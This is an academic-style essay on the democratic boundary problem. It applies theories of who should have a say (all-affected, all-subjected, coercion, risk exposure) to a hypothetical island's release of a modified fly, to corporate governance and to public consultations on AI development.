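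The history of the middle-class voter of 1832 shows why an official should distrust complaints about dilution, but not every such complaint is false. He wanted to keep workers out of decisions that affected them at least as much as him, whereas the gatherer wants to keep people with no stake in her livelihood from having power over it. Dilution wrongs a voter only when it shifts influence to people who have much less to gain or lose than she does.

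Lagerspetz argues that including too many people can also take away self-government, which he regards as the value behind the all-affected principle. When a million unaffected people vote with a thousand affected ones, the thousand "are at the mercy of the unaffected". They may get what they want, but only because of what the others happen to prefer. He argues that Goodin's premises oddly imply that a large country could harmlessly annex a small one if the new citizens received equal votes, and that demands for secession, regional autonomy or local government would be pointless. He thinks the right to keep others out may matter as much to a self-governing group as the right to bring people in.

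Goodin can answer that his claim was only about the consequences of the vote. That defends the claim but makes it much narrower, because someone could accept every premise about random voting and still object to the annexation. Goodin does want genuinely local matters left to local voters, but the reason he gives is that local bodies can often handle them efficiently and effectively. If a distant capital could run the valley just as well, that reason would no longer apply, though Lagerspetz's still would.

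Existing democracies routinely include unaffected people, as Lagerspetz points out. Most laws directly affect only some citizens, such as the elderly, farmers or an ethnic minority, yet every citizen has a say in all of them. The only systematic correction is to leave some matters to local government. Lagerspetz argues that citizens have a further interest in such laws because their representatives make them in the name of all, and he doesn't conclude that democracies wrong farmers whenever townspeople help to elect the legislature that sets farm policy. A port resident could claim the same interest in the decisions of the release board, which acts for the whole island, but a voter in another country could not.

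Goodin gives a different defence of equal votes, also in Bowman's collection. A parliament decides a wide range of matters, and a person with little at stake in one usually has more at stake in another, so everyone's stakes may be roughly equal over the years. He says this does not work for single-purpose bodies, such as a school board or a water board. The release board is also a single-purpose body, so a gatherer who loses there because of indifferent voters gets no later vote in which the positions are reversed.

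### Consultations open to everyone

These arguments concern votes, but many public bodies offer a hearing instead. The case for including everyone seems much stronger there, because a witness with nothing at stake can't outvote a gatherer. She still takes up the board's time, though, and adds to the evidence that somebody has to read.

Gregory (2017), in *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations*, argues that these drawbacks are often serious enough to defeat the purpose of consulting people. He reviews the practice, common in North America, of inviting everyone whom a pipeline, road or mine might affect. When hundreds or thousands of people take part, each may get only ten to fifteen minutes before a panel, or one or two written pages, so it makes sense to stick to a single interest. An angler talks about fish and a shopkeeper about trade, even though both care about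 jobs and the river. The panel hears how people differ but little about what they share, and nobody has time to question anyone's factual claims.

The number of concerns quickly becomes unmanageable. Gregory cites a study of fracking, the extraction of gas or oil by fracturing rock, which listed 264 risks and gave little guidance on what to do about them. After hearings on the proposed Northern Gateway pipeline in Canada, citizens waited months while officials assembled 209 recommendations behind closed doors. When there is too much evidence for anyone to absorb, the decision makers choose what to emphasise and make the trade-offs according to their own values. In his account, this shifts power to the officials who run the process, and the promise to hear everyone becomes an excuse for ignoring what people say.

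Arithmetic supports his point about time. If the release board sat for forty hours a week and gave each witness ten minutes, hearing all 10,000 onion-seed farmers would take about 42 weeks. Hearing all two million people on the coast would take about 160 years. Until the hearing ended, the board would in effect be choosing to leave things as they are, so even the shorter hearing would do harm. The growers would lose much of another harvest, and their insecticide would keep drifting into other people's wells.

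Gregory argues from examples and does not compare open consultations with narrower ones. He grants that narrower ones can also go wrong, and that most real consultations mix several formats. Many of the people in his examples also had a real stake, so he mainly describes problems caused by large numbers, which arise whether or not the participants have a claim to be there. These problems still bear directly on Goodin's advice. If an official adds every doubtful name to a list of witnesses, each affected person receives less attention, and the seed farmer with the most to lose gets only the same ten minutes as a clerk who has nothing to contribute.

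Gregory recommends organising the process better. Facilitators can help people work out what they care about most, separate ends such as health from means such as better nutrition, and group similar concerns together. He writes that in the best consultations, participants weigh the concerns themselves and revise their views after hearing from others. A smaller group could do this on behalf of a larger one, although someone would have to choose its members.

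Arrhenius's distinction between an ideal and a practical method of decision partly defends inclusion. Someone can believe in wide inclusion as an ideal without having to hold a hearing for two million people, because slowness and expense are objections only to the practical method. But Goodin's asymmetry is most useful as practical advice to someone compiling a register, so its defenders have to account for the delay and expense of including too many.

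### Impartial outsiders

Outsiders might also improve a decision. Frazer (2013), in *Including the Unaffected*, defends giving power to people who have no stake in the outcome. He argues that they are naturally impartial, whereas affected people can achieve only an artificial impartiality, and that impartial participants make better decisions for those affected. He doesn't think the unaffected have a right to be included, or that excluding them wrongs them. He is arguing against Dahl, who held that people whose interests a decision does not significantly affect can't justify a claim to be included.

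Courts use jurors with no connection to either party for the same reason. In the valley, port residents who studied the evidence might find that the gatherers would lose everything without the traps, and that the traps would do the fruit growers only slight harm. Their votes could then stop a narrow majority from ruining the gatherers.

Frazer's defence doesn't support Goodin's, and may conflict with it, because Goodin needs unaffected people, such as the port's residents, to abstain or vote at random so that they don't change the result, while Frazer needs them to think about the question and change the result for the better. It also matters how they come to take part. A dozen people who spend a week hearing both sides can become informed and stay impartial. Ten thousand voters with no reason to read about the valley may be impartial but know nothing about it, or may care enough to vote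 because they are not impartial.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Defenders of the asymmetry can also argue that the official can remove a wrongly included person before the next vote, whereas the harm from wrongly excluding someone may be permanent. If a gatherer's herbs disappear because the fly got into the valley, adding her to the register afterwards will not bring them back.

This is a better argument than the one about random votes because it doesn't require outsiders to be indifferent. But it compares removing a name, which corrects the register, with losing the herbs, which is the effect of a decision. It should compare a decision that went wrong because of missing voters with one that went wrong because of extra voters. If port residents outvote the gatherers, the valley gets no traps and the fly moves in. Striking the residents off the register afterwards won't bring the herbs back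 either.

Whether a decision can be undone depends on the option chosen. Traps can come down next year, but nobody can recall the fly once it has spread through the valley. If extra voters wrongly keep the traps up, the fruit growers lose a harvest or two before the board corrects its mistake, but if the absence of some voters wrongly keeps the traps from going up, the loss is permanent. The argument is therefore a good reason to include people whose claim to a vote is doubtful when they might object to an irreversible step, and to require a wide margin before taking one. It is not a similar reason to include such people when they would vote for that step. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a grower may go bankrupt or a child may fall ill from the insecticide in the well.

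Removing people may also be harder than the argument requires. Lagerspetz observes that large groups who have gained the vote have almost never lost it again without violence and the collapse of the constitutional order. Even voting ages almost never go up. The release board could more easily make a mistaken inclusion temporary, by drawing up a new register for each decision or appointing members for a fixed term. But anyone granting a permanent right to vote should assume that it will last.

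The weaker version of Goodin's claim, that over-inclusion is the lesser wrong, can still guide the official if she knows roughly how much worse exclusion is. Suppose that wrongly excluding a person is ten times as bad as wrongly including one. She should then include anyone whose chance of having a claim is better than one in eleven, because at one in eleven she is ten times as likely to wrongly include the person as to wrongly exclude them, which offsets the difference in badness. "When in doubt, include" is therefore too simple, since a claim can be doubtful enough to justify leaving someone out even though wrongful exclusion is the worse mistake.

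The ratio also changes as the register grows. One extra coin tosser has practically no effect on the valley's vote, but an official who considers each name separately could approve 10,000 of them, each for a good reason, and raise the chance of a wrong result from zero to 42%. She has to consider the likely size of the whole group before applying the rule to anyone in it.

### Proxies for an unbounded population

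Goodin's ideal electorate extends through time as well as across the world. But people who don't yet exist can neither vote nor abstain, so a living person would have to vote on their behalf. This makes the conditions under which over-inclusion is harmless very hard to meet.

A proxy's job is to vote for the side she thinks best for the people she represents, so she neither abstains nor votes at random. If she casts one vote for each of them, all those votes go the same way, and her mistakes don't cancel out as those of separate voters partly do. If a hundred port residents each toss a coin to decide their vote, they reverse the valley's decision about 2% of the time. A single proxy who casts 100 votes on one coin toss reverses it half the time, and she would do so just as often with only 21 votes.

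Even in a small population, future people could outvote the living. Suppose an island has 30,000 people and each future generation is the same size. A proxy with one vote for every member of the next two generations would have 60,000 votes against the 30,000 of the living. If the population has no foreseeable end, there is no last generation at which to stop adding votes. Adding them all is over-inclusion on the largest possible scale, unless future people have a claim to equal votes. Even if they do, living islanders should know that they have handed almost every decision to whoever appoints the proxy.

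None of this affects the half of Goodin's argument that concerns exclusion. A decision to wipe out the fly will affect future islanders whether or not anyone speaks for them. They also can't protest, sue or write to a newspaper, as a seed farmer might if the board left her off its register. Leaving them out altogether is therefore serious under-inclusion if they have any claim at all. Goodin concludes that, because they can't vote, democratic principles require limits on what today's majorities may do to them.

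The argument therefore supports giving absent people some say, provided that its power doesn't grow with their number. The board could have a duty to study long-term effects, hear someone who speaks on absent people's behalf, or give them a fixed number of seats. If one of the release board's nine members votes on behalf of future islanders, she can decide the result only when the other eight split evenly. That limits the damage if she is mistaken, or if future people turn out to have no claim. It also limits how much she can protect them, because the fly will be released over her objection if five of the other eight members want it.

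## Narrower tests for inclusion, applied to companies and AI developers

An official who can't safely add every doubtful name to her register may want a test that leaves fewer names in doubt. The all-affected principle counts any effect a decision has on people's interests, while its rivals count only one kind of effect, such as giving people orders or forcing them to do something. A narrower test could keep the release board's electorate manageable, but it might also leave out the mainland seed farmer, who stands to lose her living.

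Supporters of narrower tests also doubt that having a stake gives anyone a right to decide. In an essay in Bowman's collection, David Miller points out that job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. He thinks people with interests at stake can usually demand only fair consideration. But his example works because the committee excludes every candidate. The release board excludes only some of the people with a stake, since its members answer to the growers' government and not to the seed farmers'.

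### The people whom rules bind

Dahl gave the all-affected principle its best-known wording in 1970, but he later preferred a different test, writing by 1989 that an association's electorate should include all adults subject to its binding decisions. The all-subjected principle is this test plus the requirement that nobody else have a say.

In Bowman's collection, the philosopher Vuko Andrić defends this principle by starting from what "democracy" means. Democracy is a people governing itself, so the people who make the rules must be exactly the people who have to obey them. This requirement isn't met if even one resident must obey but can't vote, or if even one outsider can vote but need not obey. To govern someone, in the ordinary sense, is to bind or coerce her, not merely to affect her life.

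Andrić tests the all-affected principle on four decisions a state might make. It could subsidise its timber industry when a neighbouring country badly needs it to subsidise metal. It could demolish an old church, holy to foreign pilgrims, to make room for housing. It could go to war with the neighbour, or build heavy industry on the border, where the wind will carry the smoke across. Most people would let the state decide alone on the subsidy and the church, even though foreigners have a lot at stake, but not on the war or the heavy industry. The principle seems to explain the judgments about war and heavy industry better than those about the subsidy and the church.

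Andrić replies that the war would still be wrong if the neighbour's citizens could vote on it but were too few to stop it. He concludes that some other moral consideration, not their exclusion, must explain the wrong. But his example shows only that including the victims is not enough to make the war acceptable. A judge who takes a bribe and convicts an innocent man does two wrongs, and the conviction would still be wrong without the bribe. The neighbour's citizens may likewise have one complaint about the war and another about having had no say in it.

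The release of the fly is similar to the smoke example. On Andrić's view, the seed farmer should have no vote because the board gives her no orders, though the island may still treat her unjustly by ruining her.

The political scientist Ludvig Beckman, another contributor to the collection, argues that claims to inclusion arise wherever some body makes rules by an established procedure and has authority to settle what they mean. This covers housing associations, sports clubs and companies as well as states. It excludes a highway robber, who coerces his victims but makes no rules for them. It also excludes table manners, which are rules that nobody enacts, so there is no decision to take part in. On Beckman's test, the technicians at the laboratory that bred the fly would have a claim to a say over their working rules.

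### How far subjection reaches

The all-subjected principle is attractive partly because it seems to give votes to roughly the people who already have them. Goodin and Arrhenius, in an essay in Bowman's collection, dispute that it does. An American statute forbids anyone, anywhere, to give material support to terrorists, and any state's courts may try a pirate. If being bound by a law entitles a person to vote on it, everyone in the world should have a vote on laws like these.

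More ordinary laws also cause problems for the principle. Suppose Sweden bans betting websites based in the country, wherever their owners live. A Swede who has no such website is subject to the ban only in the sense that it would apply to her if she opened one, and the same is true of an Australian. If the principle counts only people whom a law currently requires to do or avoid something, the electorate becomes too small. For example, only polluters could vote on a law against polluting a river, which would exclude the people who drink the water.

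Goodin and Arrhenius find that mixing the two readings matches present practice best, so that a law binds everyone in the territory, whatever they do, and no one outside it. They object that this assumes the territorial restriction the principle was supposed to justify. Requiring that a person be subject to a significant share of a state's laws doesn't help either, because deciding which share is significant means considering how much those laws matter to her, and that brings back the all-affected principle.

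Miller answers that a hypothetical prosecution does not shape anyone's life, and few foreigners know that American terrorism law covers them. In his view, people earn a vote by living under rules that open some options to them and close others. A state whose laws reach too far should withdraw them rather than give everyone in the world a vote. This is a good answer about terrorism law, but it makes the emphasis on rules look arbitrary. The fly could shape the seed farmer's life more than most statutes do, by taking away her livelihood.

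The principle also has an odd result for future people. Most laws have no end date, so a parking regulation passed today may bind islanders born in sixty years. Wiping out the fly will impose no rule on them. By this principle, they would have a better claim to a say over parking, which they can change as adults, than over a release that they can never reverse.

### Force, domination and solidarity

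The political theorist Arash Abizadeh proposed that everyone whom a decision coerces should have a say in it. Stehr (2023) explains in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* that, under this test, an action coerces a person if it "directly and pre-emptively" takes away options or threatens her with sanctions. On this view, she should have a say because coercion infringes her autonomy, and a share in the decision makes up for that. Abizadeh used this test to argue that no state may control its borders unilaterally, because border guards coerce foreigners who want to enter. Miller denies that immigration controls coerce anyone.

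Nobody threatens the seed farmer, but releasing the flies would take away her option of growing seed. It is hard to say whether the release would do so directly, because the effect would depend on the wind and several generations of flies. Stehr doubts that one company's carbon emissions directly coerce anyone, partly because nobody can tell which damage they caused. The fly release is a clearer case because the farmer's loss could be traced to a single board's decision.

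Domination is a broader idea than coercion. In the republican tradition of political thought, one party dominates another if it can interfere with the other as it pleases, without any check. A slave whose master is kind and never uses the whip is still dominated. Gray's case for inclusion is an argument of this kind, because it holds that the seed farmer has a complaint even if the fly never leaves the laboratory.

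But a vote may do little to protect people from domination. If the farmer belongs to a small minority, the majority can still outvote her. A court that could stop the release, or a treaty that required her government's agreement, would protect her better. Future people can't go to court, and the living have power over them while they have none over the living. Institutions can't remove that imbalance, but they can make the living justify to someone how they use their power.

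Miller would choose electorates by looking at what makes a democracy work. He argues that for members to be political equals, the same group should decide many matters over the years, so that each person can expect to win more often than not. Their interests should also be linked closely enough that no permanent majority forms. Solidarity gives losers a reason to comply and winners a reason to offer terms that the losers can accept. Like Song, Miller finds that equality and solidarity often favour existing states.

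A single vote shared by the island and the coast would do badly on both counts. But Miller's values describe a group that could govern itself well, and a person can have a strong complaint against a group without being a suitable member of it. His essay offers her a better answer. He separates who decides from where the decision applies and which matters the group may decide. If a decision affects people across a border, one can change any of the three. For example, the island could lose the power to release organisms that cross the strait, and the two governments could negotiate such cases.

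| Test | Who has a claim | The seed farmer | An islander born in sixty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected | Those whose interests the decision affects | Yes | Yes, if the interests of people who don't yet exist count |
| All-subjected | Those whom the decision binds | No | Not over the release, perhaps over lasting laws |
| All-coerced | Those whom the decision forces or threatens | Only if she loses her option "directly" | Doubtful, for the same reason |
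| Non-domination | Those under someone's unchecked power | Yes, though a court may help more than a vote | Yes, but someone else must apply the check |
| Equality and solidarity | Those who can govern themselves together as equals | No, though the island's powers may shrink | No, since they can't take part in the group's decisions |

### Who should govern a company

The laboratory decides to breed the fly, and how to test it, long before the release board meets. If the laboratory is a company, its shareholders normally elect the directors who make those decisions. Advocates of workplace democracy want the workers to have that power, or at least share it. Stehr accepts their case and argues that it also applies to people other than workers.

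Under the all-subjected principle, inclusion would stop close to there. A contract to sell a machine fixes what each side owes, but an employment contract leaves much open because nobody can list in advance everything a worker will have to do, and the employer fills the gaps with orders. Similarly, a supplier that has built its whole plant around one car maker's parts may have to follow that customer's instructions almost as one of its departments would. But people who live beside a steelworks have no contract with it, and the principle gives them no say even if the managers leave the gates open for ventilation and the neighbours have to put up with the noise.

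Stehr argues that this leaves out what people most fear about companies, which is their power over those who never dealt with them. Large banks had no formal authority over the world economy, yet their conduct brought on the financial crisis. Private individuals also affect one another without owing one another a vote, but Stehr sees two differences. Individuals have a right to run their own lives, which companies lack, and companies can raise far more money and last longer than any person.

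He concludes that only the all-affected principle fits the company, and accepts that a large company's electorate may then include everyone in the world. Like Arrhenius, he treats this as an ideal to approximate. The worldwide electorate could leave some decisions to smaller groups, as long as everyone affected had a part in setting the agenda. For example, it could let the workers at a Hungarian car factory settle their own shifts.

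Stehr relies on Goodin's argument about random voting, so he is not worried that people elsewhere might outvote the Hungarians. He grants that random votes could outweigh those of a very small affected group, but thinks this would hardly ever happen in practice. In a worldwide electorate it could happen regularly, for the same reason that the port's coin tossers could overturn the valley's vote. Letting the factory decide avoids this, but only by excluding people whose inclusion was supposed to be harmless.

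Rival companies have a lot at stake in each other's prices and products, so they belong in the electorate too. But firms can hardly compete if their rivals help run them. Stehr takes this as an argument for replacing the market with democratic planning.

### Giving orders and causing harm

González-Ricoy and Magaña, in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, see the same result as a reason to reject the principle. They propose judging any test of inclusion by the reasons for wanting democracy at work. They require inclusion to restrain the objectionable use of corporate power and to keep production efficient. A firm must at least do no worse than independent contractors trading with one another, because otherwise there would be no reason to have it. Giving workers power seems to pass, since one review they cite found that putting employees on company boards had either no effect or a slightly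 positive effect on productivity and profits.

In their view, the all-affected principle fails both requirements. Seats for competitors would distort the prices that firms use to decide what to produce. The principle also includes people who have no ground for complaint. If a cooperative buys from one trader rather than another, the other may lose a lot of money, but that doesn't entitle him to a vote on the cooperative's purchases. Stehr suggests that the people affected could vote to keep competitors out. González-Ricoy and Magaña answer that if men and women together voted to end women's suffrage, the remaining electorate would still be undemocratic.

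They argue that the principle also overlooks an important difference between staff and outsiders. The fumes from a badly run waste incinerator may harm its workers and its neighbours equally, but the company also tells the workers what to do for half their waking hours. The company makes it harder for the neighbours to pursue their own aims, while it replaces the workers' aims with its own. Under the all-affected principle, the two groups can differ only in how much they are affected.

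This difference calls for different remedies. A firm is efficient largely because managers can give workers new tasks without renegotiating a contract each time. The law can't abolish that open-ended authority without abolishing the firm, so workers need a share in controlling how it is used. But a government can forbid toxic fumes or break up a monopoly without putting anybody on the company's board.

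González-Ricoy and Magaña therefore combine the all-subjected principle with separate requirements of justice. Workers would share final authority over the company, and so would nominally self-employed people who work under its orders, as many delivery riders do. Environmental, safety and competition laws would protect everyone else. González-Ricoy and Magaña also consider giving a share of control to every outsider whom the company objectionably harms, but they prefer regulation because a board with many constituencies finds it harder to agree, to set managers a clear goal and to check whether they have met it.

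This is convincing for the incinerator, because one government has authority over both the plant and its neighbours, and government inspectors can measure the fumes. The laboratory is a harder case, because the mainland's regulators have no authority over it and the island's regulators answer to islanders. Laws to protect the seed farmer would therefore raise the boundary problem again, as Goodin's compensation rules did.

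Regulators also need to know about a danger before it causes harm. With a new organism or a new kind of software, the company's staff may be the only people who understand the risk. Outsiders would then need someone inside the company, perhaps an inspector with a right to see the test results and delay a release. An inspector would add expense and delay, but the efficiency requirement shouldn't rule her out, because longer delays are worth accepting when the possible harm is worse.

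### What "democratising AI" can mean

Much of this argument has recently moved to companies that develop AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing control over how it is governed. They warn that these goals can conflict. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download lets more people use and develop it, but nobody can recall the copies if people later vote to restrict it. Easier access doesn't help a person who never wanted the technology, and while a share of the profits might compensate her for some harms, only shared control gives her a say in how the technology is governed.

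Nasi (2026), in *When is AI democratic?*, judges AI by its results as well as its design. On this account, AI is democratic when it helps spread power more evenly instead of concentrating it, so a company could hold many consultations and still fail to meet this standard.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more participation. He argues that AI as such creates no special demand for democratic legitimacy, and that broad participation would duplicate existing institutions. He adds that participation would take time and money, which people have in unequal amounts, and that the public can have moral blind spots. He would rather make existing government agencies more democratic. His point about duplication is strongest for a country's own citizens, who can vote out the government that appoints the regulators. Foreigners have no such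 institution to duplicate, and Himmelreich himself observes that AI affects a global society.

William Chan (2026), in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, asks who should take part in an AI company's research and in the internal bodies that oversee it. He uses four criteria: whether the company's decisions affect a person's interests, whether she shares the group's solidarity, whether she is subject to its authority, and whether including her would have good effects. He argues that employees do well on all four while outsiders clearly meet only the first, so employees should remain the main decision makers and outsiders should have a modest voice.

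Chan's criteria suit everyday product decisions, such as how a chatbot's menus should work, but they fit much less well when the company might cause a catastrophe for strangers. The strangers then meet the criterion of affected interests as strongly as anyone could. Chan's scheme still counts that criterion as one point out of four, whether a person might die or be slightly inconvenienced.

Including people on the basis of solidarity may even make decisions worse, because people who share a company's culture may also share its optimism and its profits. Suppose that releasing the fly would earn each of the laboratory's 200 employees 5,000 units, and that it carries the same one-in-fifty chance as before of costing each of 10,000 seed farmers 50,000 units. The employees would gain a million units in total, while the farmers' expected loss is ten million. If the employees voted on their interests,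 they would approve the release unanimously.

Subjection also doesn't separate employees from outsiders as sharply as Chan needs. Employees take orders, but they can quit, even if doing so may be very hard on them, whereas outsiders can't escape a risk that might reach them anywhere. As for good effects, Chan doubts that outsiders need equal power to learn about AI or contribute useful views, and employees do know more about the technology. But the main benefit of including people at risk may be that they have different interests, which employees can't supply however much they know.

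Chan also argues that the demand for outsiders to have some say is too weak to be controversial, while the demand for an equal say needs a much stronger justification. But there are many options between these two. An outside body could have the power to delay a release, or hold a few seats on the board, without its members having the same say as employees in everything the company does. A company can also dissolve a purely advisory body whenever it likes. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it less than two weeks later, after protests over its membership.

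Chan's broader aim is to give employees more power against their managers. Some of the largest technology companies have called for democratising AI while dismissing their AI ethics teams, and he thinks a more equal workplace would protect people who raise concerns. He concedes that employees may unanimously support a dangerous project, and he relies on democratic states to restrain the company in that case. But the voters of one state would then control a company whose mistakes could kill people in every other state. Chan considers the question of who belongs to that electorate too broad to settle within AI policy, although it is the most important question for people abroad.

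### Public consultations on AI

AI developers and governments have already asked for the public's views. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers chose a group that resembled the country's population in age, sex, income and region. Participants had to be American but did not have to be Anthropic's customers. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

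Anthropic trained a small research model on the principles that won broad support. It did not adopt the list for its products, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The company decided how much influence the participants had, which was real for the research model and slight for the products.

OpenAI ran a more international exercise in 2025, asking just over 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers to contested questions. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages as a result, but rejected a suggestion that models should produce more tailored political content, because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. That may well have been the right decision, but it also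 shows that OpenAI had the final word. The exercise included foreigners, though a thousand people can't speak for everyone abroad whom the models affect.

Governments usually consult by inviting written comments. When the White House prepared its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it asked all interested parties to respond and received more than 10,000 submissions. People who had never used AI could respond, and the invitation did not exclude foreigners. This process had the widest eligibility of the three but probably gave each person the weakest say, because officials had no duty to follow or answer comments. People also had to hear about the invitation and find time to write, which favours companies and organised groups over someone like the seed farmer.

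None of the three exercises included anyone appointed to speak for future people. In their exercises, the two companies also took the existence of the models for granted. Participants could help decide how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, but neither company asked them whether to build a more powerful one or what chance of disaster would be a reason to stop.

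## Consent, veto and voice for people exposed to a risk

A chance of disaster is harder to fit into a theory of inclusion than a certain loss. Suppose again that the altered fly has a one-in-fifty chance of crossing the strait. The onion-seed farmers would probably keep their crop whatever the release board decides. If the board approves the release and the fly stays on the island, the farmers will have run a risk but lost nothing, and an islander could reasonably ask whether the decision affected the farmers at all.

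### Exposed but never hurt

The case for counting only outcomes is simple. If the fly never reaches a farmer's fields, she sells the same seed at the same price as she would have if the release had been refused. If she never heard about the release, she didn't worry about it either, so it is hard to name anything she has lost.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example of what this view implies. An engineer must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She doesn't reinforce it and the load gets across, so if only outcomes count, she did the right thing. Hansson objects that most people would disagree, and that the view gives no guidance, because nobody could have known beforehand which choice was right.

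Goodin's circle already makes actual effects a poor guide for the official who compiles the register. Those effects also depend on chance factors such as wind direction, which she couldn't know in advance even if she knew how the vote would go.

Even after a decision has taken effect, it may be impossible to find out whom it harmed. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill instead of 10, but no doctor can tell which five the chemical made ill. A second chemical raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. It also makes five more people ill, but nobody can distinguish the increase from chance. Hansson uses these cases to argue that undetectable harm still matters. They also show that it may be quite easy to list the people a decision exposed to a risk even when nobody can list those it harmed.

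Some philosophers hold that exposure to a risk itself leaves a person worse off. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, reports John Oberdiek's view that imposing a risk on someone reduces her autonomy even if the harm never comes. Jonker relies on a narrower claim, that people whom one bad shock could push into poverty have fewer worthwhile options while the danger lasts and may protect themselves in ways that keep them poor. A seed farmer who hears about the fly might plant less, or find that her bank won't lend to her. Even someone who counts only outcomes would have to include these losses. But Jonker's argument doesn't cover a farmer who never hears about the release.

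One can also wrong people without harming them. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, give the example of a reckless driver who happens to hit nobody. A pedestrian he narrowly missed has a complaint about how he treated her, even if she didn't notice the car.

Deciding who should have a say doesn't require settling whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm. A person can believe that only injuries are harms and still want a say in how fast strangers drive past her house. Her say is useful only before an accident, when she is exposed to the risk but not yet injured. That seems a sufficient reason to give people a say on the basis of exposure.

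The difficulty is that people expose one another to risks all the time. Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. Hansson points out that if any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Nozick saw no principled way for a theory of rights to set a limit below which chances can be ignored, since such theories count even the theft of a penny as a violation. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, have not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

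If exposure is what counts, all 10,000 seed farmers would be on the register, whichever way the wind later blows. Onion growers on other continents could be added too, because the fly might reach them in a crate of fruit. This group would still be smaller than Goodin's worldwide electorate, but much too large for the kind of consent a doctor asks of a patient.

### When everyone holds a veto

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however small the risk and however large the benefit. If the same rule applied to technology, nobody could impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. But Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medical treatment typically involves only one patient.

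Suppose each person refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* people agree is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The table gives this chance for two rates of refusal.

| People who hold a veto | All agree if each refuses with probability 0.001 | All agree if each refuses with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |
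| 2,000,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

For an even chance that all 10,000 seed farmers agree, each farmer's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 14,400. For the two million people on the coast, it would have to be about one in 2.9 million per person. Hardly any proposal is that popular, even if it would benefit everyone.

Real refusals are not independent, because neighbours talk to one another and read the same newspapers. They tend to agree or refuse together, which makes unanimous agreement more likely than the table shows. In the extreme case, if all 10,000 farmers always decided alike and refused one time in a thousand, they would agree 99.9% of the time. But a farmer who doesn't mind the risk could still refuse until the growers pay her, and so could each of the other 9,999. This bargaining would probably make agreement less likely.

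Vetoes can also block every option at once. Hansson imagines one person who wants to drive in a town and another who wants to heat a house with coal. Each endangers the other slightly, so each could forbid the other's activity. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". On the island, a herb gatherer could veto the fly, and a family whose well contains insecticide could veto further spraying. The growers would then have no protection for their fruit. A rule that gave people a veto only over new risks would avoid this, but it would leave the family with the insecticide.

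Philosophers in the social contract tradition sometimes replace actual consent with the consent people would give under fair conditions. Hansson's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Risk* (2007, later revised) compares two versions. In both, people choose a society without knowing their own place in it. John Rawls gives them no probabilities and expects them to make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi lets them assume an equal chance of being anyone, so they choose the society with the highest expected well-being.

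In the case of the fly, Rawls's choosers would look first at the seed farmer who might be ruined, while Harsanyi's would weigh her loss against everybody else's gains. They could easily reach opposite decisions, and neither version requires anyone to consult the farmer. Hansson concludes that the device helps little with real risks, because the uncertainty people actually face is not about who they are.

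### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to have one's health or property put at risk by others, and tests and revises rules for when that right can be overridden. The first rule allows a risk whenever the total benefits exceed the total risks, but it would let a factory endanger its neighbours because the rest of the country benefits. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

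Drivers can justify the danger they pose to one another because each of them is allowed to drive. Exchanges of risk can also be indirect. Someone may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, but use the product of a distant factory whose neighbours buy what the first one makes. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But such a system could still give most of the gains to a protected class, while a class of workers does all the dangerous jobs and is barely better off than it would be outside society. So he adds that the system must be equitable.

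Hansson's rule answers the paralysis objection, because nobody can block a project simply by refusing. It also requires the board to give reasons for exposing each particular seed farmer, whereas ordinary risk-benefit analysis requires it to show only that the release does more good than harm in total.

That might be difficult. The system must benefit the farmer herself, and she gets little from the growers in return for a one-in-fifty chance of ruin. This remains a problem even if the mainland's factories send smoke across the strait and the coast as a whole benefits from its dealings with the island. A fund that replaced her income if the crop failed might make the exchange fair. Without one, the release would seem to fail Hansson's test, no matter how much the coast's orchard owners gained.

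The rule works best for people who face many moderate risks and receive many benefits over a lifetime. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, which could destroy the system before the exposed people received their share of the benefits. Hansson similarly objects to a common defence of maximising expected benefit, that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, because nothing could even out a nuclear war. The rule is also less convincing for future people, who cannot expose the living to any risk in exchange for the risks they inherit.

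Hansson's rule also sets a standard for the decision but leaves open who applies it. Suppose the board believes the system treats seed farmers fairly and the farmers disagree. If the board's opinion settles the matter, the rule protects the farmers only as long as the board judges well.

### The exposed, the beneficiaries and the deciders

Hansson and the philosopher Hélène Hermansson developed a three-party model for finding such conflicts. It sorts the people concerned with a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can have several of these roles. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) turns the model into a three-step method: identify the people and their roles, look for troubling combinations of roles, and then examine each person's balance of risk and benefit and how fairly the risks and benefits are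 distributed. The table shows the first step for the release board.

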